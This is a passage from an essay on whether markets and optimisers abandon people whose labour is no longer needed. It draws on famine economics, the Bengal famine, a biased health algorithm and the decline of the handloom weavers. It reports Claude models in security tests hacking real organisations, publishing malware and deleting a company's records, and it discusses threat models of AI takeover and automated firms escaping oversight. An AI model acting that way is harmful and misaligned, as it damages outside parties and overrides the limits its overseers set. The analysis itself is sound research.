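Competition also excuses some choices better than others. It may force the factory owner to dismiss the workers, but it is a weaker excuse for opposing a tax that every competitor would also have to pay. Governments compete for business too, so they may need to agree with one another before they can safely impose such a tax. Where such an agreement is possible, officials who refuse to negotiate it do so by choice.

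That room to act might not last. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the ministers best able to protect people's incomes would be those in office while employers still needed workers, and many of them would have retired before anyone went hungry. Young would ask their successors to repair what they still could, and Nussbaum would add that the retired ministers were guilty of doing nothing.

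## Whether an efficient market can leave people to starve

In *They've traded more for cigarettes / than I've managed to express* (2011), the statistician Cosma Shalizi imagines an economy of three people. Alice, who runs a restaurant, has just roasted a turkey. Dives is a rich artist who has already eaten. He has built a machine that imitates digestion, and he would pay up to $5,000 to film it consuming the turkey. Lazarus is starving outside Dives's building. The turkey would keep him alive for another day, but he owns only some rags and a dime.

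Lazarus offers Alice ten cents for the turkey and Dives offers eleven, so she sells it to Dives and Lazarus dies. The result is Pareto efficient, since giving Lazarus the turkey would have made Dives worse off. Dives does not have to be rich, because anyone with eleven cents and a use for the turkey could have outbid Lazarus. More restaurants would not help Lazarus if each had a customer who outbid him.

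If Alice had sold the turkey to Lazarus for his dime, that would have been Pareto efficient too, because no sum of money would persuade a starving man to give up the food. In the other outcome, Lazarus dies because he has only ten cents' worth of effective demand. Shalizi concludes that economic efficiency depends on who owns what. The essay doesn't call for abolishing the market, which would feed Lazarus if he had money.

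The story leaves out things that might save Lazarus in a real economy, such as a chance to earn a wage and more than one turkey. The economists Jeffrey Coles and Peter Hammond built a model in which people starve even though they can work and there is plenty of food.

### When people cannot live without trading

In the 1950s, Kenneth Arrow, Gérard Debreu and Lionel McKenzie gave a rigorous mathematical basis to the claim that free markets are efficient. They studied Walrasian equilibrium, in which everyone takes prices as given and those prices make supply equal demand in every market. The first theorem of welfare economics states that any such equilibrium is Pareto efficient.

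The standard theory also assumes that everyone could survive without trading. Since people trade only when it makes them better off, this assumption rules out starvation. Coles and Hammond (1993), in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival*, object that very few people could live for long on what they own and make themselves.

They wanted to know what happens without this assumption, because the answer affects what governments should do. Freer markets may prevent starvation if people starve only because monopolies, taxes or other faults stop markets from working properly, but may not if people can starve even when markets work perfectly.

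### A farming economy with twice the food it needs

Coles and Hammond describe farmers who all grow the same crop and want only to eat as much of it as possible. Suppose growing one unit of the crop takes one unit of land and one unit of labour. Each person can supply four units of labour and must eat one unit of the crop to stay alive. There are 100 people and 200 units of land. Sixty people own no land, and the other 40 own five units each.

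The land can produce 200 units of food, twice what everyone needs. But farming all of it takes only 200 units of labour, and 100 people could supply 400. If everyone stayed alive, half the available labour would have no use, so landless people would compete for work by accepting lower pay.

Pay would fall to a quarter of a unit of food per unit of labour, which gives a full-time worker exactly enough to live on. It could not stay any lower, because no landless person would survive to work. The 40 owners could farm only 160 units of land by themselves, so they would raise pay to get the rest farmed. Pay would then take a quarter of the crop, and competition for land would push rent up to the other three quarters.

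Farming all the land takes 50 full-time workers. The owners fill 40 of these jobs themselves, which leaves ten for the 60 landless people. The other 50 starve. Each of the ten landless workers eats one unit, and each owner eats 4.75 units, one from working and 3.75 from rent. Together, these 50 people eat all 200 units.

The outcome is Pareto efficient, even though half the population is dead. Keeping one more person alive would take a unit of food, and that person could not add to the harvest because all the land is already in use. The landless workers have nothing to spare, so the food would have to come from an owner, who would be worse off. Nobody has cheated or wasted any food, and there is no monopoly. Coles and Hammond write that this economy can reach equilibrium only after starvation has removed the excess labour.

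This example uses a slightly looser kind of equilibrium than the standard Walrasian one, because the people who die would have worked at the going wage if they could have found a job. But Coles and Hammond also prove that in large economies where people's needs vary, a Walrasian equilibrium exists under fairly mild conditions, and some people may die in it. The first efficiency theorem still holds, so starvation in such an equilibrium is not a market failure in the economist's usual sense.

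They also prove that the starving could not save themselves by leaving the market and trading with one another. In the example, the landless would have plenty of labour but no land. A strike might do more for them. If all 60 refused to work, the owners would lose the 40 units of food they could not grow alone, so they might offer up to 40 units to end the strike. That would feed 40 landless people instead of ten, but 20 would still die. Such a strike cannot happen in a Walrasian equilibrium, because every worker takes the wage as given.

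### When labour is worth nothing

In another of Coles and Hammond's cases, land is distributed differently and the wage falls to zero. Suppose that 60 of the 100 people own three units of land each, and the other 40 own half a unit each. The total is still 200 units. The 60 larger owners can supply 240 units of labour, more than enough to farm all the land, so nobody will pay for anyone else's work.

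Landowners now receive the whole value of the crop. The 40 small owners can rent out their half units, but this brings them only half the food they need, so they die. Each larger owner eats three units. The others would lose nothing even if all 40 went on strike.

Fewer people die than in the first example, even though labour is worth less, because more people own enough land to live on.

### A tax that saves everyone and a subsidy that saves no one

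In the first example, the government could save everyone by giving each person two units of land. Each would grow and eat two units of food. The government could instead leave the land with its owners, tax rent at 50% and share the money equally.

With everyone alive, there is again too much labour, so the wage falls to zero and rent rises to one unit of food per unit of land. Total rent is 200 units. The tax raises 100, which gives each person one unit, just enough to live on. An owner of five units of land keeps 2.5 units of food after tax and receives one unit from the tax, for a total of 3.5. Each of the 40 owners has 1.25 units less than in the untaxed market. Their combined loss is 50 units, enough to feed the 50 people who would have died without the tax.

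After the tax, the labour of the landless is still worth nothing, and they live entirely on a transfer. A tax on wages could not fund the transfer, because there are no wages to tax. The new outcome is also Pareto efficient, so Pareto efficiency gives a government no reason to prefer the market in which 50 people die.

Subsidising food, a common response to hunger, saves nobody in this model. Suppose the government pays half the price of food and finances this by taxing wages and rent at 50%. Farmers now receive two units of money for each unit of the crop instead of one, so competition doubles the wages and rent they pay. The tax then takes half of both, so buyers have the same income as before and pay the same price for food, and the same 50 people starve.

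This result depends on the assumption that a unit of the crop always takes the same amounts of land and labour. If farmers could grow more by putting extra workers on each field, taxes on land and labour might change how many people they hired. Coles and Hammond acknowledge this. They also show that the government could save everyone by spending the rent tax on food and giving it away, because that amounts to the same transfer.

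Owners might also choose to feed the starving, but as Posner recognised, each might leave the giving to the others. If they all wanted the starving to live but gave too little, the market outcome would be inefficient, because a tax to feed the starving could leave everyone better off. The 50 deaths are efficient only if the owners do not care enough about the starving to pay for their food.

Coles and Hammond think the model's main limitation is that it leaves out time. In a real famine, crops fail, prices rise, people leave home to look for food, and many die of disease before they starve. The model can't show how often markets leave people to die, but it does show that a market can be efficient without everyone in it surviving.

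### How people lose their access to food

The economist Amartya Sen made a similar argument about real famines. In *Poverty and Famines*, Sen (1981) begins by pointing out that people can starve even when their country has enough food. A person's "entitlements" are everything they can legally obtain by using or exchanging what they own, including their labour, along with benefits such as a pension or unemployment pay. People starve when they cannot obtain enough food in any of these ways.

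Sen uses "entitlement" only to describe what the law lets people have, whereas Nozick used it to argue about what they should be allowed to keep. Someone may have no entitlement to food in Sen's sense even if letting them starve would be a terrible wrong.

For someone who sells one thing and buys food with the money, the most food they can obtain is:

F = q × p / f

Here q is the amount they sell, p is its price and f is the price of food. Suppose a barber gives 50 haircuts a month and charges the price of a kilogram of rice for each, so the barber can buy 50 kilograms. If rice becomes five times as expensive and the price of a haircut stays the same, the barber can buy only 10 kilograms. If customers also start cutting their own hair to save money, and the barber gives only 20 haircuts, the barber can buy only 4 kilograms.

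People who are equally poor may not be equally at risk of starving. A sharecropper and a farm labourer may both own nothing but their ability to work. The sharecropper receives part of the crop and can eat it whatever its market price, while the labourer receives money, which may buy very little when food prices rise.

Sen argues that rich countries avoid famine because of social security, and that high average incomes are not enough. When he was writing, large numbers of people in Britain and the United States were unemployed. Nobody wanted their work at the time, but the law gave them an income anyway, and he thought many of them would have starved without it.

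The Ethiopian province of Wollo shows how little a market may do for hungry people who have no money. Its harvest failed in 1972 and 1973. Sen estimates that Ethiopia's total food production fell by no more than about 7%. A main road ran through the worst-affected area, so traders could have brought food in. But farmers who had lost their crops had also lost the income to buy food. In October 1973, food prices in one of the hardest-hit districts were within 15% of their pre-drought level, and traders were sending some food out of Wollo to richer cities.

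### Bengal in 1943

Sen's best-known case is the 1943 famine in Bengal, then a province of British India. He puts the death toll at about three million, twice the official estimate. Many of the victims died of cholera, malaria and smallpox after the worst of the starvation had passed.

In 1942, the year before the famine, Japan occupied Burma, which used to send rice to Bengal, and in October a cyclone and then a fungus damaged the most important rice crop. The government-appointed Famine Inquiry Commission set out in 1944 to find the causes of "the food shortage", and concluded that a serious lack of rice was the main cause of the famine.

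Using the Commission's own figures, Sen calculated that the supply of rice in 1943 was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years. It was 13% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. After adding wheat and allowing for population growth, he found about 9% more grain per person than in 1941.

But a labourer's pay bought far less rice. Sen used the records of a farm and a dairy to compare wages and rice prices in one district. Between December 1941 and May 1943, the daily wage for unskilled men rose by 35%, while the price of rice rose to more than five and a half times its earlier level. A day's work then bought only 24% as much rice as before. Less detailed figures for the whole province also show wages falling behind food prices.

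Sen calls this a "boom famine". The government was spending heavily on the war and printing money to pay for it. Soldiers, builders and factory workers had more to spend on food, while most farm labourers did not share in the boom. Farmers and traders then held back rice because they expected its price to keep rising. As hunger spread, people stopped buying fish, milk and haircuts, and those who sold them became poor as well.

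The losses followed this pattern. In a survey of five villages that Sen cites, 52% of farm labourers' families became destitute, compared with 18% of peasant farmers' and sharecroppers' families. A larger survey found that fishermen were especially likely to become destitute. They had suffered from rising rice prices and from a military order to remove boats that an invading Japanese army might use.

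### Whether there was enough rice

Sen's critics think his supply figures are wrong. The economist Peter Bowbrick argues in *Professor Sen's version* that they rest on a crop forecast. Officials made the forecast while the crop was still growing, by estimating how much land farmers had planted and how much rice it would probably yield, so it would not have fully allowed for damage before the harvest. Sen knew the figures were poor and adjusted them in ways he thought favoured his opponents, but the adjusted figures were still based on a forecast rather than on what farmers had harvested.

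In *Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency*, the Irish economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda (2010) gives evidence that does not depend on the forecast. In the summer of 1943, the government searched for hidden rice. It sent people into villages across the province, and in August officials visited 250,000 homes and businesses in Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah. The searchers found about 300,000 tons in the countryside, hardly any of it surplus, and practically no hoards in Calcutta. Ó Gráda also argues that if speculators had been holding back large amounts of rice, prices would have fallen further once they sold it the next year.

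Ó Gráda doesn't think anyone can calculate the shortage accurately. One leading merchant estimated it at a million tons. Bengal grew about nine million tons in a normal year, and even that provided less than 2,000 calories a day for each adult man or the equivalent, so the province had very little to spare.

A shortage would not refute the entitlement approach, because food supply helps determine what people can obtain, along with wages, prices and benefits. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen said that falling food production had contributed substantially to some famines but not to others. Ó Gráda's own statistics support Sen on one point, because the districts where the harvest fell most were not generally the ones where most people died. *Synthesizing the Malthusian and Senian approaches* tries to combine the two explanations by treating starvation as a form of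 scarcity, caused by either a general lack of food or some people's inability to obtain it.

The disagreement does affect what could have saved people. If Bengal had enough rice, the government might have prevented most of the deaths by giving the poor money and making sure hoarders sold. If the province was a million tons short, money alone would have let some hungry people outbid others, so the government would also have needed to ration food strictly or bring in more. Sen agrees that, whatever caused the famine, stopping it required a large public supply of food.

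### Who got food

Calcutta's factories produced more than half of India's war supplies. In August 1942, with the government's help, the city's main business association set up a scheme to guarantee food for its members' workers. By December it covered 620,000 people. Sen adds 170,000 workers in similar schemes and another 300,000 who worked for the government, the railways, the port or the city. More than a million workers and their families were therefore safe from starvation. Officials called the workers who mattered most to the war the "priority classes". Ó Gráda reports that the government seized rice from mills and warehouses in and around the city to feed them.

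As the dependence argument predicts, the government protected people whose work it needed for the war and did much less for farm labourers. Bengal had so many labourers that it grew its largest rice crop on record in 1943, while hundreds of thousands of them were dying or leaving home to look for food. Bengal still needed labourers to bring in the harvest, but not as many as it had.

Protecting Calcutta also raised food prices for everyone else. When the government failed to buy enough rice at controlled prices, it began in March 1943 to pay market prices in the countryside, and rice there became much more expensive. Market prices put food out of the labourers' reach, but the government had helped raise those prices by buying rice for the people it had already decided to feed.

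Bengal is a poor test of a free market because officials had removed boats, fixed prices and stopped neighbouring provinces from selling rice to Bengal. A defender of markets could reasonably say that open trade would have brought in food from places where it was cheaper. The central government allowed free trade in eastern India in May 1943, but ended it in July after prices in the other provinces soared. Wollo is a better example of a market moving food away from hungry people, though the Ethiopian government also played down the famine and was slow to help.

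The British government's decision not to send food was more direct. In January 1943 it refused most of a request to ship 600,000 tons of wheat to India, before anyone had officially recognised the famine. By late July the Viceroy, who headed the government of India, was asking urgently for food. According to Ó Gráda, the war cabinet replied that hoarding had caused the shortage, and offered only 100,000 tons of barley from Iraq and up to 50,000 tons of Australian wheat. In September it decided it could not spare ships to send more.

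Leo Amery, the minister responsible for India, had argued for sending food. He wrote in his diary that Winston Churchill might be right, as far as the war was concerned, to think starvation among "anyhow under-fed Bengalis" less serious than among "sturdy Greeks", but that he gave too little weight to Britain's responsibility for its empire. Ó Gráda concludes that Bengal could have coped with the shortage in peacetime and blames the famine mainly on the government's wartime priorities.

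We can't divide the deaths into those caused by the market and those caused by these decisions. A labourer might have died both because a day's pay bought a quarter as much rice as before and because the government did not bring in food or provide enough relief. The market explains why labourers were in more danger than sharecroppers, while the decisions explain why factory workers in Calcutta were safe and why the government did so little to rescue people once it knew they were starving. Officials in London and Delhi could make these decisions without wanting anyone to die, because they gave the labourers' lives less weight than the war, and for months many of them also believed there was no real shortage.

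People whom the war effort did not need still received some help. Charities opened kitchens in Calcutta, and the government accepted responsibility for relief there in August 1943. *The Bengal Famine*, also by Bowbrick, describes relief as adequate only in Calcutta. Starving villagers who reached the city were more likely to survive than those anywhere else in Bengal, although thousands died in its streets. At the end of October the government passed a law to remove destitute people from the city, and it sent many of them to camps outside. Critics said it was much better at keeping them out of Calcutta than at looking after them.

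## What an optimiser does to things its objective leaves out

The officials who fed Calcutta's factory workers gave farm labourers' lives some weight, though much less than they gave the war. An optimiser searches for whatever scores highest on its objective, which may give some things no weight at all. AI researchers have studied what happens to those things.

Suppose a factory manager can split a budget of £100 between output and safety, and receives a bonus for output alone. Each pound spent on guard rails could have raised the bonus if spent on output, so the manager spends the whole budget on output. The manager need not dislike the workers, and would have no reason to remove guard rails that cost nothing.

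The bonus may still work well at first. Suppose the owner wants both output and safety, and values the arrangement at √output + √safety, so the first few pounds spent on either do the most good. If the factory starts with 10 on output and 90 on safety, the value is 12.6. As the manager moves money into output, the value rises to 14.1 at an even split, then falls to 10 when safety gets nothing. The bonus rises throughout, so an owner who watched only output would think the factory was improving long after it had begun to get worse.

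### When a partial objective makes everything worse

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this. In their model, a person uses a robot to improve the world. The person values L features of the world, but the robot's objective includes only J of them, because nobody can list everything they care about. More of any feature is better, but resources are limited, so past some point the robot can increase one feature only by reducing another. It keeps changing the world as long as it can raise its score.

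The first result is that if the robot settles on a final state, every feature missing from its objective will have fallen to the lowest possible level. The proof is that if any safety were left, the robot could cut a little of it, put the freed resources into output and score higher, so it could not have settled.

That might not be a disaster, since the lowest possible level might be tolerable. The second result gives two conditions that make it a disaster. Any large enough change to the world, in any direction, must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad for the person, and at least one feature the objective leaves out must be able to fall far enough. The person's wellbeing then ends up below any given level, however low, whichever J features the objective mentions and however the robot searches.

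The first of those conditions depends on how much good a feature does for the resources it uses:

sensitivity = (∂U/∂s) / (∂C/∂s)

Here s is the amount of the feature, U is the person's wellbeing and C measures the strain on resources. Sensitivity is roughly the extra wellbeing from devoting slightly more to that feature. Under some technical assumptions, the condition holds if sensitivity falls towards zero as the person gets more of the feature. Many ordinary goods seem to be like this. For example, a tenth guard rail prevents fewer accidents than the first.

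Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends videos or articles. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Total value is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares cannot add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community wellbeing is extremely hard to measure, so the designers score the site on revenue and engagement only. If revenue and engagement start at 1, and diversity and wellbeing at 7, the total is 16. It rises to 20 when all four reach 5. But the score keeps improving until revenue and engagement are both about 7.1 and diversity and wellbeing are zero, at which point the total has fallen to 14.1.

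The loss in this example is modest because diversity and wellbeing cannot fall below zero. The theorem is alarming only where something can fall very far, as a person's access to food can. The theorem also suggests why legal minimums matter. If a safety law made the factory manager spend at least 40, safety would still fall to the lowest permitted level, which would now be 40.

One remedy is to forbid the robot from changing anything its objective does not mention. A manager who had to keep spending 90 on safety could raise output only by using the other 10 better. Every gain in the score would then be a real gain, provided the objective valued the features it did mention correctly. This remedy is difficult to apply because the robot would have to leave alone many things that nobody has written down.

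People could also keep changing the objective. In the worst case this does not help. The robot might destroy a great deal of something the objective leaves out for a tiny gain in its score, so the only safe course is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore consider a robot that puts everything it takes from one feature into another. People can tell this robot to pursue the features that currently do the most good, and give it new instructions before the trade stops being worthwhile. The factory owner, for example, would reward output until the split was even and then stop. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and does not prevent them from changing its objective. If people use both remedies together, the model eventually reaches the best possible state.

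*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups this work with other proposals to limit how powerfully a system optimises. A less determined manager might have stopped at 60 and left the factory better off than before the bonus.

### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

American hospitals and insurers have used algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that one widely used algorithm passed over many Black patients who were sicker than the White patients it selected.

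The programmes were meant for people with the greatest health needs, but insurance records don't measure need. The developers trained the algorithm to predict each patient's medical costs for the coming year, which seemed sensible because sick people usually cost more to treat. They did not include race as an input. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered enrolling those between the 55th and 97th.

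Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers suggested other causes, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. An accurate forecast of cost therefore understated how ill Black patients were. Around the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8.

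To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors had corrected very little of the problem, since Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if enrolment had followed the scores alone.

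Past spending reflects the care people managed to get, so it is closer to effective demand than to need. Patients who had received too little care therefore looked as if they would need less in future.

The algorithm only made forecasts, whereas the factory manager moved resources from one use to another. But the programmes had few places, so a place given to a healthier patient was unavailable to a sicker one. Nothing in the study suggests that the developers wanted this, and Obermeyer and colleagues warn that such bias is especially harmful because it can come from reasonable choices.

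The harm was easy to reduce once somebody had measured it. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers then helped build a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, using the same kinds of data and the same training process. It reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Finding such problems does not always require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a method on the same problem with a sample of 1,024 patients.

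Other users may not have made the change. Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* reports that New York regulators told the insurer UnitedHealth to show that its algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. In a statement for a Senate hearing, US senator Ron Wyden (2024) identified the developer as UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum. But Obermeyer (2024), *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, written testimony for the same hearing, says that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today".

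A federal rule now forbids health-care providers to discriminate through tools like this one. According to CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, providers must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age and similar traits. This duty would cover the algorithm in the study, which used age and sex. A tool that used none of these traits could do the same harm without falling under the duty, though the general ban would still apply to it. It is uncertain how strictly the government will enforce the rule. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* called the government's intentions "less clear" after a reorganisation of the health department, but the department's own notice (HHS, 2026) said that the core protections remained in effect after a court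 struck down other parts of the rule.

### Whether slight concern would be enough

Some AI researchers fear a far more extreme version of the same harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued that a very powerful AI could kill people without hating them, because they are made of "atoms which it can use for something else."

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that an indifferent AI might still consume people and their planet, even though they contain very little of the universe's energy and matter, because it would not have to choose between them and everything else. It could take anything worth more than the effort of taking it, and the living things on Earth hold a lot of energy. An AI that collected all the sun's light for its own use would freeze everyone without touching the Earth.

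Soares adds that people who had built one powerful AI might build another that could rival the first. An AI that killed people to prevent this would intend their deaths rather than be indifferent to them, because removing them would be a step in its plan. If they died because it took the sunlight, their deaths would be a side effect, and its plan would work just as well if they found another way to keep warm.

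Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that Soares should ask how much an AI would gain by killing everyone. He guessed that the gain would be between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources the AI could eventually obtain. An AI that cared about people even slightly might give up that much to spare them. Christiano still thought an AI takeover could easily kill billions, for example in a conflict over control.

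Soares doubts that it would be easy to make an AI care slightly about people. That concern would have to last as the AI became more capable and reconsidered its goals, and he thinks ensuring this is almost as hard as giving an AI good values in general. He accepts that affection can protect those who are no longer useful, as it does the horses that people still keep because they like them.

Whether slight concern would be enough also depends on what form it takes. Suppose the factory manager's bonus counted each pound spent on safety as worth a hundredth of a pound spent on output. The manager would still spend nothing on safety, because a pound spent on output would always add more to the bonus. If the manager instead always set aside 1% of the budget for safety, safety would get £1 from a budget of £100 and £10,000 from a budget of £1 million. Christiano's argument works for the second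 kind of concern, which would lead an AI to spend more as its resources grew, but not for the first, which would make no difference however rich the AI became.

Some existing AI systems have harmed outsiders while trying to complete a task. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. Each model's task was to find a piece of secret data. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, assumed that the test covered it, and deleted some of the company's records.

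In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. It now judges that the models showed "recklessness", meaning a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, and "biased reasoning", because they tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task. Anthropic was assessing its own products, but it has given METR, which evaluates AI systems, access to investigate independently.

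The models gave outsiders' interests some weight. One unreleased model stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real, although in most reruns it carried on. In later tests, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it encountered clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. Slight concern for people may therefore fail to protect them even when protecting them would require almost no sacrifice, because a system can reason its way to the conclusion that no real person is at risk. The models had been instructed to attack something, so the tests do not show how often this would happen elsewhere, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

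### Processes that continue whoever runs them

Nobody is in charge of an economy the way a manager is in charge of a factory or a developer is in charge of an AI system. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes how an outcome can still happen reliably without anyone directing it. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step.

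Critch gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler soon catches up. Different people may lead at different times. Someone who wanted to keep a friend away from the restaurant might find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade the friend alone.

Critch then tells three versions of a story about a "production web", and everyone dies in each. In the first, companies buy software that can do managers' jobs, and companies without it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another. They replace their workers, who receive generous retirement packages, and sell people plenty of cheap goods. Later the companies no longer need to keep people happy, and they gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to live. In the second version,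 software replaces engineers before managers. In the third, banks automate too, and countries with strict rules relax them to avoid falling behind.

The versions end the same way because competition removes slow producers, whoever they are, and returns the economy to the same course after a disturbance. Critch advises against treating such a process as an agent, so the concept explains how "the system" could abandon people without having attitudes. It also implies that persuading one owner to keep the workers on will achieve little. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, recommends looking at monopolies, regulation and unions instead of particular firms.

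Critch's stories show how such an ending could happen, but they don't establish how likely it is. Christiano objected that competition explains why companies produce and invest so much, but not what happens to the proceeds. An AI that faithfully served its company's shareholders would presumably work hard to get them food if they were running out. Critch answered that boards would gradually stop checking what their automated chief executives were doing, because the checks slowed the company down. The boards might all want to slow down together but fail to reach an agreement.

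The two disagree mainly about how much a company would lose by continuing to serve people. Christiano thinks it would lose very little, and expects the worst harm from competition to come through war or insecure property. Critch thinks even a small disadvantage could matter in the early stages, when companies that seek only to grow could quickly overtake the rest. If Christiano is right, shareholders might do well, but people who owned no shares would have no company working for them, even if the machines stayed loyal to their owners.

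O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that AI systems could take on the aims of the economy they are built in. If the economy pursues endless growth, they write, developers would be training AI to pursue it too, and the "opportunity cost of this growth could be humanity itself". They do not expect greater efficiency to solve the problem, because a factory that uses less energy for each product often makes more products.

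The inference from the economy's aim to the AI's aim needs more support. A company that trains a system to answer customers' questions is not training it to increase national income. Commercial pressure could still influence which behaviour developers reward, as it did when websites began ranking articles by clicks. But this would give different systems different partial objectives, most of which would not be growth.

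Proposed remedies include caps on the use of resources and "satisficing", or aiming for enough of something instead of as much as possible. A factory manager who only had to reach an output of 60 would leave 40 of the budget unspent. That money could pay for safety, but somebody would still have to spend it on safety.

### How far a market resembles an optimiser

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem does not apply directly to a market, which has no single objective. Firms such as a bakery and a hospital have different aims, and each has its own profit. If one company stops making a medicine, another may see a chance to sell it, whereas the robot in the model has no competitor to provide what it neglects. Competition protects people reasonably well as long as they can pay.

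The theorem also assumes that the robot keeps going until it can't improve its score. Many firms carry on with habits that cost them money, and some owners accept lower profits to keep long-serving staff. The pursuit of profit may therefore do more good than harm for a long time. Stronger competition, or software that finds every saving, would bring the economy closer to the point where the harm outweighs the good.

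Property rights also limit companies but not the robot, which can take resources from anything its objective omits. A company can't lawfully take a family's house just because it has a better use for the land. People that companies no longer need usually lose out because nobody buys their labour, not because somebody seizes their belongings.

A market weights people's wants by the money they can spend, and the starving labourers in Coles and Hammond's model are the extreme case. But people can gain or lose spending money, whereas the features missing from the robot's fixed objective stay missing. If someone with no money starts receiving a pension, a baker has a reason to serve them, even if the baker cares no more about them than before.

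People inside an economy can also change its rules. A legislature that taxes pollution or sets a minimum income does roughly what the factory owner does by rewriting the bonus. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's conditions for this remedy are harder to meet in an economy. Their robot must not interfere when people change its objective, but companies can lobby legislatures, a danger that *Gradual Disempowerment* emphasises. The robot must also work slowly enough for people to react, but many of the biased health-care algorithms were still used to select patients five years after Obermeyer and colleagues published their findings.

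## What has happened to people who were no longer needed

The dependence argument implies that a group will get less support when its work loses value, and history offers a partial test of this. Weavers, factory workers and the citizens of whole countries have been in a similar position, and their outcomes have ranged from near-famine to guaranteed government jobs.

### Britain's handloom weavers

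Spinning machines made Britain's handloom cotton weavers prosperous before power looms ruined them. After inventors mechanised spinning in the 1770s, mills produced huge amounts of cheap yarn, which people still had to weave by hand. In *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, Allen (2017) estimates that the number of handloom weavers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. In the early 1800s, about one British man in ten wove cotton, and weavers earned two or three times as much as labourers.

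The weavers' bargaining power was partly self-defeating, because their high pay helped to bring about the power loom. The first commercially successful model, which William Horrocks patented in 1802, passed the thread across the cloth only about 35 times a minute, compared with 65 for a good hand weaver. But a factory could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day, women would operate it for less than handloom weavers earned, and one operator with an assistant could soon manage two looms. A standard piece of handwoven cloth then cost 300 pence, and Allen calculates that a power loom could beat that price at 33 passes a minute. If weavers had still earned as little relative to labourers as they did around 1770, the piece would have cost 245 pence, and a power loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute to compete, a speed engineers did not reach until about 1820. In Ulster, where wages were low,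 linen weavers kept their handlooms until the famine of the 1840s made labour scarcer.

Allen's figures show how quickly the power loom then took over:

| Year | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | hundreds | 0% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% |
| 1835 | 188,000 | 108,894 | 71% |
| 1850 | 43,000 | 249,627 | 97% |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 100% |

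The weavers' pay collapsed well before their numbers did. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that their average weekly earnings fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. A weaver's weekly income could buy 281 pounds of food around 1800, averaged across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat, but only 103 pounds by 1818–25.

The dates suggest that machines were only part of the cause of the fall in handloom weavers' pay, though Acemoglu and Johnson present it as a case of machines displacing workers. In 1820 power looms still wove only a tenth of the cloth, and the number of handloom weavers was at its peak. Weaving was easy to learn and a loom cost little, so newcomers kept joining even as pay fell. During the first collapse, manufacturers still needed handloom weavers as a group but could easily replace any one of them. By the 1830s they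 hardly needed handloom weavers at all.

Few weavers could move to better work. Cotton factories employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820, and other trades were full. W. E. Hickson, who investigated the weavers for the government in 1840, thought the young were finding better wages or leaving the trade. He pitied the old most. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history, quotes his description of weavers with failing sight and limbs who could not leave the loom "till they leave the world and the trade together".

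### What Parliament refused and what parishes paid

The weavers repeatedly asked Parliament to set a minimum rate of pay. A House of Commons committee called the idea "wholly inadmissible in principle" in 1808, and another rejected it in 1811. In 1835 a third committee recommended a bill to regulate wages, and the MP John Maxwell asked the Commons for permission to introduce it. Charles Poulett Thomson, the minister responsible for trade, replied that the bill would make the weavers' distress ten times worse, according to Hansard's *Hand-loom Weavers*, the official record of the debate.

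Another opponent, John Bowring, argued that if the law fixed the price of a job at ten shillings, a starving weaver who could find work only at nine would take the nine. If the law did raise pay, he said, manufacturers would switch to power looms even faster. Hansard records that the House voted 129 to 41 against letting Maxwell introduce the bill.

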